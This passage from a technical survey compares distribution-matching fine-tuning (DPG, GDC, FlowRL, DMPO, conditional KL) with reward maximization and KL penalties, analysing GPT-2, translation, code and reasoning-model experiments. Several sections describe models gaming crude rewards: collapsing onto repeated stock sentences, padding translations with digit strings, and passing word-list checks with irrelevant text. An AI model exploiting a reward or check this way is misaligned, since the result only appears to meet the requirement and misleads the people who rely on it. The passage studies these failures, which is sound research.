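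Long texts make the weights much noisier. The ratio P(x)/q(x) contains π0(x)/q(x), which is a product of one ratio per token. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a 40-token text one standard deviation above average has 3.5 times the weight of one that is one standard deviation below. At 1,000 tokens, the factor is about 560, and a few texts dominate each batch. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the usual remedy in reinforcement learning: correcting each token separately instead of multiplying the ratios. This is more stable but only approximates the correct weighting of whole texts.

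The problem is smaller when the target specifies probabilities for each next token, as it does when a model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. In this setting, *D^2-OPD* (2026) computes the forward KL by summing over the teacher's most probable tokens. Sampling tokens from the student instead would again produce very large weights wherever a token is probable under the target but rare under the student. A requirement such as "contains WikiLeaks" applies only to the complete text, so it doesn't provide the next-token probabilities needed for this sum.

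Larger batches reduce the noise but require more compute. Kruszewski and colleagues trained GPT-2 to use the word "amazing" with batches of 128 to 4,096 texts, keeping the total number of texts the same. Models trained with small batches also used the word fairly often but ended up extremely far from the target distribution, which a developer tracking only the word's frequency would have missed.

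### Targets that a network cannot match

Even with unlimited samples, the trained model may be unable to match its target exactly. Kim and colleagues point out that softmax probabilities never reach exactly 0, so no fine-tuning, including DPG, can completely rule out a text that the base model could write.

Khalifa and colleagues examined the gap using samples from the target itself. They drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 4,100 of these and used the other 500 to check the fit. The fit was best when 56% of the model's texts contained the word, and higher shares came with overfitting. The remaining gap is therefore not specific to DPG. But with so few training examples, the result could be due to either a shortage of data or a limit of the network.

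Setting the probability of a forbidden word to 0 at every step guarantees that it never appears, but also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining texts. Suppose half of the base model's texts begin with "What the", and 90% of those go on to a curse, compared with 10% of the others. Then only 10% of the base model's curse-free texts begin with "What the", but a model that blocks the curse word at each step still begins half of its texts that way.

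Kim and colleagues also prove that some targets cannot be matched by any efficient language model, assuming that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. In their construction, the base model writes a puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and b accepts the text if the solution is right. A model that matched the target would write only puzzles that have solutions, so the probability it gave to a puzzle could be used to tell quickly whether a solution exists, which should be hard under the assumption. This is a worst case, and requirements about words or topics may be much easier. A requirement can be hard to learn even if the base model often meets it. For example, Khalifa and colleagues mention a rule that accepts or rejects texts by a hash, a scrambled numerical code. About half of all texts would pass, but the network would have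 no pattern to learn.

When the model can't match the target, the choice of divergence affects which approximation it settles on, as Go and colleagues emphasize. The other option is to correct the output after training. Kim and colleagues sample from the trained model until a text passes the check. If s is the share of texts that pass and g is the distribution of those texts, the Pythagorean identity gives

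KL(p‖πθ) = KL(p‖g) − log s

A lower forward KL therefore limits both the number of discarded samples and the distortion that remains after filtering. In the "amazing" experiment, the model trained with the largest batches had a forward KL of 1.47 nats, and 57% of its texts contained the word. Discarding the other texts would remove −log 0.57 ≈ 0.56 nats and leave 0.91.

The remaining 0.91 nats come from acceptable texts that are too common or too rare. Kruszewski and colleagues removed most of this distortion by also discarding some of the overproduced texts. Their method keeps each text with a probability proportional to P(x)/πθ(x), capped at 1. This lowered the divergence to 0.08 nats, and every remaining text contained the word, but only 10% of the samples were kept.

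Both corrections need a check that can run every time the model generates a text. Without one, a matched model will sometimes break the rule. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), which applies distribution matching to theorem proving, accepts such failures in exchange for greater diversity. According to its ethics statement, failed proofs pose little risk of harm, but failures are more concerning when the requirement is a policy on how a model should behave.

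## What the first comparisons on small models found

Between 2020 and 2022, researchers at Naver Labs Europe and their university collaborators compared distribution matching to reward maximization with and without a KL penalty. Their models had at most 125 million parameters. Plain reward maximization damaged the model in almost every task. The results for matching versus a KL penalty are harder to interpret, because the penalized models often met the requirement more reliably but also drifted further from the original model, and a single hand-picked setting largely determined how far.

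### Seventeen requirements for GPT-2

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* tested the smallest GPT-2 on 17 separate tasks, each with a yes/no requirement. In nine tasks, the text had to contain a particular word, ranging from "US", which appears in about seven of every 1,000 GPT-2 texts, to "amusing", which appears in about six of every 100,000. In four tasks, it had to contain at least one word from a list on a topic such as kitchens or politics. In the other four, a classifier had to give it a label such as "very positive" or "clickbait".

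For each task, Khalifa and colleagues trained a model with each of four methods. The first was GDC, the distribution-matching method. The next two used REINFORCE, one with a reward of 1 for texts that pass and the other with P(x) as the reward, which is GPT-2's own probability for texts that pass and 0 for all others. The fourth was the method of Ziegler and colleagues, which uses PPO to maximize the pass/fail reward minus a KL penalty.

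REINFORCE met the requirements soonest and most often, but it moved very far from GPT-2 and lost most of its diversity. Averaged over the tasks, the penalized models passed slightly more often than the matched ones, but they were less diverse and their training was much less stable. The matched models stayed closest to GPT-2. Some of their texts still failed when training stopped, but their pass rate was rising.

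The penalized model collapsed badly on the "very positive" task. When P(x) was the reward, all 10,000 samples were the sentence about supporting journalism. The penalized model wrote that text 4,418 times and another, beginning "Be the first to know", 3,560 times, so two texts made up about 80% of its output. Khalifa and colleagues report a similar lack of diversity across samples in five of the 17 penalized runs.

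The KL penalty could allow this because its strength, β, changed during training. It started at 0.2, and a controller raised it when the drift from GPT-2 exceeded 6 nats and lowered it when the drift was smaller. If GPT-2 produces each of the two sentences about once in 7,000 texts, a model can devote 80% of its output to them while drifting only about 6 nats. That rate is plausible for stock phrases from news websites, though nobody reports it.

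The comparison also favored matching. The matched models trained on batches of 2,048 texts and the others on batches of 256. Small batches hurt policy-gradient training, so some of the instability may come from this difference. For the diversity scores, Khalifa and colleagues sampled each token only from the most likely candidates that together hold 90% of the probability, which hides differences among rarer words.

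One of their analyses does compare the methods on equal terms, by taking 4,000 passing texts per task from each and counting how often each token occurred. The matched models had the longest tail of rare tokens, and so the richest vocabulary.

They also compared matching with two ways of steering a model's sentiment that don't involve this kind of fine-tuning. PPLM adjusts a model's internal activations as it writes, and CTRL is a 1.6-billion-parameter model that responds to codes such as a review rating. On 500 continuations of openings like "The pizza", the matched model was positive 56% of the time and PPLM 52%. CTRL was positive 28% of the time with its first settings and 78% with settings that suited it better. The matched model's perplexity was 13.5, about half the next lowest, but this measure was partly biased in its favor because perplexity was calculated with the smallest GPT-2,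 the model that matching tries to stay close to. The matched model's continuations were slightly less varied than those of PPLM and of CTRL with its first settings, but more varied than those of CTRL with the better settings.

### Balancing the biographies

The other experiments in the paper set targets for the share of outputs that should have a given feature. The base model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. A simple rule used the proportion of female pronouns to classify whether a biography was about a woman. In four of the experiments, every biography also had to be about someone in a given profession.

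| Required profession | Women, before (goal 50%) | Women, after | Profession, before (goal 100%) | Profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 36.7% | – | – |
| Art | 7.4% | 36.6% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Sports | 7.4% | 31.9% | 17.5% | 92.9% |
| Business | 7.4% | 37.7% | 10.1% | 82.4% |
| Science | 7.4% | 28.8% | 1.2% | 74.7% |

Every share moved toward its goal, but none reached it. Some of the shortfall may come from the target rather than training, because the loose tolerance in the search for the feature weights allowed a target with barely more than 40% women. That would explain up to ten of the 13 missing points in the first row.

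In the experiment with four professions at once, science rose from 1.5% to 20.1% against a goal of 40%, a gap about twice as large as the tolerance can explain. Art reached 31.6% against the same goal, and business and sports ended within two points of their 10% goals. Training evidently worked least well for the kind of text the network had rarely produced before.

### Four methods, ten tasks

Korbak and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2022 with the improved matching algorithm, which subtracts the baseline Z. They trained GPT-2 on six yes/no requirements: the words "amazing" and "WikiLeaks", word lists for science and politics, and positive and negative sentiment. On four more tasks, which set target shares for biographies, they compared only matching with and without the baseline. All methods now used batches of 512 texts, each 40 tokens long.

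The science task requires a text to contain at least one word from the science list, and it is typical of the four requirements that are more common. "Control" is the share of texts that meet the requirement.

| Model | Control | KL from base | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 66.7 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 100% | 5.88 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
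| Matching, no baseline | 52% | 2.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Matching, with baseline | 54% | 2.11 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

REINFORCE collapsed in all six tasks, with a KL between 65 and 117 nats. On the politics list, it wrote "the state of the state of the state", apparently because "state" is on the list. In the WikiLeaks task, one garbled text appeared 570 times in 10,000 samples.

Matching doesn't correct a crude requirement either. One sample from the matched science model begins "Fashion is no longer a matter of fashion" and keeps repeating the point. It passes, presumably because "matter" is on the science list. Matching limits how far the model moves, but it still accepts any text that passes.

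Subtracting the baseline mattered most with small batches. When distribution matching used the baseline and batches of 256, half of the texts contained "amazing" after a million samples. Without the baseline, the share never reached half at that batch size. With the baseline and batches of 2,048, reaching half took four million samples.

### The comparison at equal control

At first sight, the science table suggests that matching preserves the base model much better than the penalty does, at 2.11 nats of drift against 5.88. But the penalized model passed every time and the matched model only 54% of the time, and higher control requires more drift. If a share q of the base model's texts pass, a model whose texts pass with a share c must have a KL from it of at least

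c · log(c/q) + (1 − c) · log((1 − c)/(1 − q))

A model reaches this minimum when it changes only the shares of passing and failing texts and keeps the relative probabilities within each group the same. With q = 6%, full control requires a drift of at least 2.81 nats, and 54% control requires at least 0.86. The two models exceeded these minimums by 3.07 and 1.25 nats, respectively.

The next table extends this calculation to all six tasks, using distribution matching with the baseline. The paper rounds the base rates of the two single words to zero, so the table uses rates calculated from the base model's KL to the target, which equals −log q.

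| Requirement | Penalized: control | KL | Minimum KL | Matched: control | KL | Minimum KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 82% | 5.88 | 4.47 | 69% | 4.74 | 3.54 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 68% | 6.03 | 5.18 | 77% | 7.53 | 6.04 |
| Science words | 100% | 5.88 | 2.81 | 54% | 2.11 | 0.86 |
| Politics words | 100% | 5.92 | 2.66 | 49% | 1.35 | 0.65 |
| Positive sentiment | 98% | 5.98 | 1.64 | 60% | 1.88 | 0.46 |
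| Negative sentiment | 95% | 6.00 | 1.75 | 51% | 1.63 | 0.42 |

The penalized models all ended at a KL divergence of about 6 nats, whatever the task, because Korbak and colleagues kept the controller's KL target at 6.0. The models' drift therefore mostly reflects this setting and is weak evidence about KL penalties in general.

The controller's target of 6 nats was far too high for the four common requirements. With a reward of 0 or 1, the best penalized model never drifts more than −log q, however small β is, and for science words that limit is 2.81 nats. A model at 3 or 4 nats has already drifted further than is useful, but the controller would still have weakened the penalty because the total drift was below 6. For "WikiLeaks" the target was too low, because a drift of 6 nats allows at most about 77% control. The penalized model reached 68%.

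In theory, the two methods are equivalent at equal control, because with a 0/1 reward the right β gives the penalty the same target distribution as matching. In the science task, a penalty with β of about 0.34 would have its optimum at 54% control and a drift of 0.86 nats. Neither GPT-2 paper includes a run at such a setting.

The published numbers allow one comparison at 100% control, if we discard every failing text from the matched science model. At worst, all 1.25 nats of the model's unnecessary drift came from the 54% of texts that pass, which makes 1.25/0.54, or 2.3 nats, among those texts. Adding the necessary 2.8 nats gives at most 5.1, below the penalized model's 5.88. This requires generating about 1.9 samples for each text kept. For the other three common requirements, the same calculation gives between 4.1 and 4.4 nats, compared with about 6 for the penalized models.

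So the matched models were better in these four tasks even after correcting for control, although the penalized models they were compared with were badly tuned. The same correction doesn't favor matching in the two single-word tasks. For "WikiLeaks", the penalized model drifted 0.85 nats more than its level of control required, and the matched model exceeded its own minimum by 1.49 nats.

These last figures depend on how rare the word is, and the paper is inconsistent about that. It gives the frequency of "WikiLeaks" as one in 100,000 in one place and one in 10,000 in another, while the KL in its results implies about one in 5,100. One in 100,000 can't be right, because 77% control would then require a drift of at least 8.3 nats, and the matched model drifted only 7.53 nats. At one in 10,000, the penalized model still has less unnecessary drift than the matched model.

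### What the diversity scores and KL estimates miss

Distinct-1 shows the damage REINFORCE did in the science task but doesn't distinguish the other methods from one another or from the base model, since they all score 0.86. It is also unreliable for REINFORCE, whose model in the negative-sentiment task drifted 70 nats but still scored 0.83. That model's Distinct-2 and Distinct-3 were slightly above the base model's.

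REINFORCE stands out more consistently on Self-BLEU-5, where a higher score means less diversity. It scores 0.93 to 0.97, against roughly 0.81 for the base model. The penalized and matched models differ little. Matching is better by 0.04 or 0.05 in the four common tasks, but the penalized models had far higher control there. Texts that must all contain words from one list will share more phrases, so higher control can itself raise the score. In the WikiLeaks task, the matched model had higher control and a slightly worse score, 0.91 against 0.90. The scores therefore don't show that matching preserves more diversity than a penalty at the same level of control.

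Some estimates of the KL to the target are impossible. The penalized WikiLeaks model has a reported forward KL of 0.00, which would make it a perfect match, but 32% of its texts lack the word, so its forward KL must be at least −log 0.68, or 0.39 nats. The REINFORCE model that wrote "committee chair" has a value of 8.00, which puts it closer to the target than the base model, at 8.54, while the other five REINFORCE models have values between 88 and 264. In one biography task, even the untrained base model has a value of 0.00, although it is far from meeting the requirements.

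Importance sampling is probably the cause, because the estimate depends entirely on the qualifying texts in the sample. If one base-model text in 5,100 contains "WikiLeaks", about 90% of batches of 512 contain none. Korbak and colleagues write that the baseline brought matching closer to the target in all ten tasks, but for one biography task they report the opposite, with 0.87 with the baseline and 0.24 without it. Given the other errors, neither number is very reliable.

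The paper reports no error bars. According to its checklist, the variation between random seeds was negligible, but the text describes training with the penalty as very unstable. If a run fluctuates strongly, its final numbers depend on when it stops.

### Translation, summaries and code

The next test of distribution matching after the first GPT-2 experiments was on code. In *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a language model of source code to match its original distribution restricted to sequences that compile. Their method, KL-adaptive DPG, raised the share of samples that compiled without making the samples less diverse or less complex.

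That model wrote code without a prompt. In their 2022 paper on conditional models, Korbak and colleagues turned to tasks in which each prompt has its own target. They compared conditional DPG with REINFORCE, penalized PPO (again with a KL target of 6.0), and a version of DPG that uses one constant Z for all prompts. Each task had 5,000 training prompts and 5,000 separate test prompts.

The translation task used T5-small, a general-purpose text model, on English sentences from the European Parliament. Every number word from "one" to "nine" had to appear as a digit in the French version. Conditional DPG raised the share of translations that did this from 0.6% to about 70%. The researchers also checked overall translation quality by computing BLEU against human translations, and found almost no drop. A small drop was unavoidable because the human translators had mostly written the numbers as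 words.

REINFORCE also learned to pass, by writing long strings of digits after a few words of French, and its BLEU score collapsed. The matched model typically changed "six" to "6" and left most of the sentence unchanged. It also applied the rule where it made no sense, translating a sentence about two planned power stations, "one" in Morocco and "one" in Turkey, as "1 planifiée au Maroc, 1 en Turquie".

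The penalized model barely changed, probably because of a problem in training. At the original rate, a batch of 1,024 translations contains only about six that pass. The target distribution doesn't explain the failure, since the optimum at the initial β of 0.2 would have up to 47% passing translations, and the controller would only have weakened the penalty from there.

For summaries of news articles, again with T5-small, each summary had to name at least four entities, such as people, places or organizations, and all of them had to appear in the article. This requirement was meant to reduce invented facts. With conditional DPG, the summaries named more entities, and a larger share of those came from the article. Their overlap with human summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, also improved, although training never used the human summaries. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the original model had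 named too few entities and that the requirement happened to correct this. REINFORCE produced many names, but they were often irrelevant or invented, and ROUGE-L fell. The penalized model again stayed close to the original.

The code tasks used GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters to complete Python functions from their first line. Conditional DPG raised the share that compiled from about 40% to about 65%. In a separate run, it reduced violations of Python's style guide, which had averaged four per function. The functions' length and number of syntax-tree nodes, a rough measure of complexity, stayed near their original values. The model trained with REINFORCE wrote shorter functions, which have less room for errors. The penalized model wrote longer functions with simple structure and severe repetition.

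This last failure is expected given the KL target. If 40% of functions already compile and all prompts are equally hard, a model can reach perfect compilability with a KL divergence of only 0.92 nats from the original model, but the controller's target was 6 nats.

Using one constant Z for all prompts did much worse than conditional DPG on translation and summarization. It came close on code, especially for compilability, because the code prompts differed less in difficulty, which made a constant a better approximation.

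The quality checks are fairly narrow. The compilation test checks only syntax, so a function that passes may still do the wrong thing. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap with a reference text. Each model was tested only on the task it was trained for, so although the paper has "catastrophic forgetting" in its title, the experiments don't show whether a T5 model trained to write digits could still summarize an article.

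### The double-dissociation argument

In their paper on Bayesian inference, Korbak and colleagues use the GPT-2 results to argue that RLHF works because it minimizes a divergence. Standard RLHF combines reward maximization with a KL penalty, so either could explain its success. They argue that reward maximization without a divergence term leads to degeneration, while minimizing a divergence without reward maximization, as GDC does, works well. They call this pair of results a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology for when two patients have each lost an ability that the other kept, which is evidence that the abilities are separate.

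The experiments support the first premise well. REINFORCE degenerated in all six GPT-2 tasks of 2022 and, in one way or another, in the conditional tasks. The clearest case is the model trained with P(x) as its reward. It used the same P, and therefore the same information about GPT-2, as the matched model, yet all 10,000 of its samples were the same text. Including the base model's probabilities in the reward is therefore not enough to prevent collapse. The outcome depends on whether training maximizes P or fits the model to the distribution that P defines.

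However, the penalized models were trained with PPO, which limits the size of each update, and the unpenalized ones with REINFORCE, which doesn't. Without a run of PPO at β = 0, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the penalty. Gao and colleagues trained with PPO and no penalty, but they did not measure diversity.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what "works well" means. The Bayesian paper describes GDC's results as comparable to those of penalized training, and on drift and fluency they are at least as good. But on the four common GPT-2 requirements, GDC reached 49–60% control, while the penalized models reached 95–100%. Complying 54% of the time is not good enough for a model that must never use a slur, unless a filter can catch the rest.

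The penalized runs complicate the conclusion. The same paper proves that their objective also amounts to minimizing a divergence from a target, yet they collapsed onto a few texts in five of 17 tasks, barely changed in translation and wrote repetitive code. Explicit matching can fail too, as it did without a baseline at a batch size of 256. Minimizing a divergence doesn't prevent these failures by itself. The target also has to be good, and training has to get close to it.

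In penalized training, reward maximization and divergence minimization are two descriptions of one objective, so no experiment can show that the training works because of one rather than the other. The argument also goes wrong by treating them as separate ingredients that an experiment could remove one at a time. Matching with GDC keeps most of the machinery of reinforcement learning, including sampling texts, scoring them and subtracting a baseline, but drops the goal of maximizing a fixed reward. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that a model stays diverse only if the optimum of its objective spreads probability over many texts. These experiments can't settle whether that objective should use the forward or the reverse KL, because the methods also differed in their targets, their algorithms and how much control they achieved.

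## What larger models lose in diversity and what matching recovers

The GPT-2 models trained purely for reward ended up writing gibberish. Many developers now train reasoning models without a KL penalty (β = 0), yet these models still write readable solutions. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows one such run and calls it healthy. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned from verifier rewards on about a million sampled answers. The reward climbed, while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

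### Why the text stays readable

The main reason is probably that the reward depends on more of the text than it did in the WikiLeaks task, where a single word was enough. A solution to a mathematics problem earns a reward only if the final answer is right, and a model that writes gibberish before the answer will rarely get it right. It may also help that many correct answers share the top reward, so the objective doesn't single out any of them. But this probably matters less, because fluent and garbled texts also tied in the WikiLeaks task, and that model collapsed.

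A model's reasoning can still deteriorate when it can earn a moderate reward with little reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without a KL penalty on pictures of hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Under GRPO, responses shrank from about 600 tokens to fewer than 200, and the reward stopped improving after about 100 updates. The model had apparently learned to give valid but mediocre solutions with little reasoning.

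Varied prompts may also help, since no single text can answer thousands of different mathematics problems. But variety does not help if the same kind of output earns a high reward on every prompt. In the 2022 translation experiment, REINFORCE learned to write long strings of digits despite training on 5,000 prompts.

Lambert argues that a model stays closer to its starting point when it learns from its own samples. Learning from its own samples can't be enough either, because the GPT-2 models trained with REINFORCE did so and still drifted by 65 nats or more. PPO and GRPO also clip their updates, which limits the change from one batch but not the sum of many small changes. None of the experiments described here varies clipping alone or the range of prompts alone, so how much either contributes is unknown.

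Training also tends to stop far from the optimum. In one run from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%. If all the problems were equally hard, this gain would require a KL of only 0.06 nats from the base model. By comparison, a GPT-2 model that always writes "WikiLeaks" needs about 8.5 nats.

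Longer training does cause damage, though not necessarily to fluency. Huang, Yan and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 20 passes through the MATH training set. Without a KL penalty, the model was more accurate on tests similar to the training data, but its pass@k collapsed on the much harder Apex 2025 problems. A verifier indirectly protects coherent reasoning by checking whether each answer is right, but it doesn't check whether the model can still solve the problem in other ways.

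### What developers restrain instead

Developers first used controllers that adjusted β during training, then moved to a small fixed β, and many who train on verifier rewards now omit the penalty. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose β = 0. However, the open-instruct training code still has a fixed β of 0.05.

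Developers of such agents now worry more about drift between the model that generates the training text and the model being updated. Large training runs often use separate programs for generation and updates, and the text may come from a slightly older copy of the model, so the same token can get two different probabilities. In TMax, training became less stable when tasks took more than ten turns, but Lambert and colleagues saw no such instability below five. Several 2026 methods, including DPPO, therefore ignore tokens whose two probabilities differ too much. This keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself, not to the base model, so it doesn't bring back rare answers that training has already suppressed.

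### The crossover between base and trained models

Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF made outputs considerably less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. More recent chat models have the same problem. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) shows six answers from Qwen3-8B to a request for a well-received book, and all six name *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the model gave only about 18 different ones.

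The best-known evidence on models trained with verifier rewards comes from Yue and colleagues. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to versions trained on mathematics with GRPO. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found similar crossovers in programming and in mathematics problems with images.

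Suppose a base model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts. It then has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the rate to 0.1%, that chance falls to 23%, although pass@1 on the problem barely changes. GRPO does little to prevent this, because at the original rate only 8% of groups of eight answers contain a correct one. The other 92% of groups contribute nothing to the update, while easier problems still change the shared parameters.

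Overly cautious sampling explains only part of the loss. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens the next-token probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Generating 32 answers per prompt during training instead of eight also helped a little but didn't close the gap. Six training algorithms gave similar results, with pass@1 after training between 42.6 and 43.9 points below the base model's pass@256.

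Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is strange because a penalty for moving away from the base model should, if anything, preserve coverage, and one this small should hardly matter. The drop may be random variation between runs, and it is weak evidence about the effect of stronger penalties.

Yue and colleagues checked how much lucky guesses inflated the large-k scores by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model could solve. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME 2024, the counts were five of six and four of six. These results rule out guessing as the main explanation for the GSM8K scores, but the AIME sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

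*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed counting an answer as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, and found that trained models then did better at every k. Pass@256 also has limited practical meaning when there is no way to identify the one correct answer among 256. A user who sees only one answer is better off with the trained model.

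Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent but doesn't produce new ones. Part of their evidence is that the base model already assigns high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this comparison covers only two problems. Longer training may produce new solutions. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained for longer on a wide range of tasks, with a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically reset. Their model solved some problems that its base model failed at every attempt.

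*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes another way to reach new solutions, which uses large numbers of samples to find training problems at the edge of what the model can solve and has a teacher give guidance on a few of them. Once some answers in a group are correct, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. The method improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training did. Since the teacher supplies part of the solution, the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who also found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions can exceed its own base model at every k. The crossover is therefore common with current recipes, but reinforcement learning can avoid it.

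### Matching methods on reasoning models

Four methods aim to prevent this loss. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) and DMPO (Li, Li and colleagues) train the model to match a target distribution based on rewards. Conditional KL (Huang, Yan and colleagues) instead penalizes changes in the relative frequencies of correct answers. Targeted adaptive replay, or TAR (Li, Galhotra and Cardie), retrains the model on correct answers it is losing.

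| Method | What it aims for | How it trains | Models (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowRL | Base model reweighted by reward | Squared error in log-probabilities | 7 and 32 billion |
| DMPO | Shares within a group set by reward | GRPO plus squared error in shares | 7 billion |
| Conditional KL | Base model's proportions among correct answers | GRPO plus a penalty on correct answers | 1.7 billion |
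| TAR | Stored answers no rarer than in the base model | GRPO plus training on stored answers | 0.5 and 1.5 billion |

None of these results comes from a frontier-scale model. The largest is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 2024.

**FlowRL.** The target multiplies the base model's probability by exp(15 · r̂), where r̂ is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For an answer x with T tokens, the loss is

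[log Z + (1/T) · log(πθ(x)/π0(x)) − 15 · r̂(x)]²

A small additional network learns log Z for each prompt. Zhu and colleagues show that, without the division by T, the expected gradient of this kind of loss is equivalent to the gradient of the reverse KL to the target. Training with an ordinary KL penalty at β = 1/15 also minimizes the reverse KL to a target of this form, so "distribution matching" doesn't involve a new kind of target.

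Dividing by T, which keeps gradients from exploding on long answers, also makes the pull toward the base model extremely weak. The loss raises the log-probability of an answer in proportion to

15 · r̂(x) − log Z − (1/T) · log(πθ(x)/π0(x))

Suppose a 1,000-token answer has become e^20 times as likely as under the base model. The last term is then only 0.02, while the reward term is 15 if r̂ is 1. The update is therefore nearly the GRPO update times a constant, with log Z as an extra baseline. If FlowRL does preserve diversity, its explicit target is unlikely to be the main reason.

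On six mathematics tests, FlowRL nevertheless had the highest average accuracy at both sizes:

| Average accuracy | Base model | GRPO | PPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 23.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 35.6% |
| 32 billion | 22.7% | 38.3% | 43.3% | 48.4% |

FlowRL did worse on some benchmarks despite its higher averages. On AMC 2023, the 7-billion-parameter FlowRL model scored 54.5%, compared with 64.5% for the GRPO model. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, FlowRL reached 37.4% accuracy and 56.3% pass@16, compared with 35.1% and 54.5% for PPO. Coverage, measured by pass@16, improved about as much as accuracy.

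The direct evidence on diversity is GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how varied each model's solutions to AIME problems were. FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next best. But the ratings covered all the responses, including wrong ones, so the score could partly reflect varied mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues gave all methods the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps, but they report trying different values only for FlowRL's reward weight. The 32-billion-parameter GRPO model scored 19.0% on Minerva, below the untrained model's 27.0%, which suggests that its settings suited it badly. When Li, Li and colleagues ran FlowRL on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, it averaged 40.2%, compared with 42.5% for GRPO, so FlowRL's accuracy advantage evidently depends on the setup.

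**DMPO** compares two distributions over the eight answers sampled for each prompt. In the target distribution, each answer's share is proportional to exp(r/α). The model's shares are computed by exponentiating each answer's average log-probability per token, then normalizing over the eight answers. DMPO adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss and uses no KL penalty.

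Equally rewarded answers get equal target shares, so the extra term pushes down whichever is more probable per token and pushes up the other. This evens out their per-token probabilities, but only for answers that appear in the group. When rewards differ, the term can require extreme concentration. At the chosen α of 1/15, a reward difference of 0.1 requires a difference of 1.5 nats per token, which would make the better of two 400-token answers e^600 times as likely. Li, Li and colleagues state that a perfect match would make the model sample answers in proportion to exp(r/α), but this doesn't hold when the shares use per-token averages.

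DMPO was tested mainly on optimization problems, where a valid solution can be far from the best one. The quality score divides the value of the model's solution by the value of a conventional solver's solution (or the reverse, if smaller is better), and invalid solutions score 0. On problems with images, DMPO averaged 43.1%, compared with 38.4% for GRPO and 38.9% for FlowRL. On text problems, it scored 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

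With 16 attempts per problem, DMPO's quality score was 58.3% and GRPO's was 51.9%, although both found a valid solution about 96–98% of the time. This is indirect evidence that DMPO's attempts include a wider range of good solutions. The accuracy gains elsewhere were smaller. DMPO averaged 44.5% on mathematics and GRPO 42.5%. On seven visual reasoning tests outside the training domain, DMPO scored 37.1% and GRPO 36.8%.

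DMPO's advantage also depends on tuning α. When Li, Li and colleagues varied it on the benchmark they used for the main comparison, the quality score ranged from 38.2% at α = 1/20, which is no better than GRPO, to 43.2% at α = 1/10. Training on the matching term alone gave 38.5%, also about the same as GRPO, so the gain comes from combining that term with the rest of the objective.

### Preserving what the base model could already do

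The ordinary KL penalty discourages a model from becoming less diverse, but it also discourages it from becoming more accurate. Conditional KL addresses this weakness. For each correct answer in a group, Huang, Yan and colleagues compute the log-ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model. They subtract the average log-ratio of the group's correct answers and penalize only the remainder, with no penalty for wrong answers.

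The four-response model moved from base rates of 30% B, 9% C and 1% D to 83%, 8% and 0.8%. The log-ratios of these three correct answers are 1.02, −0.12 and −0.22. If a group contains one of each, the average is 0.23 and the centered values are 0.79, −0.34 and −0.45, so the penalty pushes B down and C and D up. If all three had become twice as likely, the centered values would be 0 and the model would not be penalized for its higher accuracy. At any positive penalty strength, the ideal optimum is the base model filtered to correct answers. An ordinary penalty approaches this optimum only as β goes to 0.

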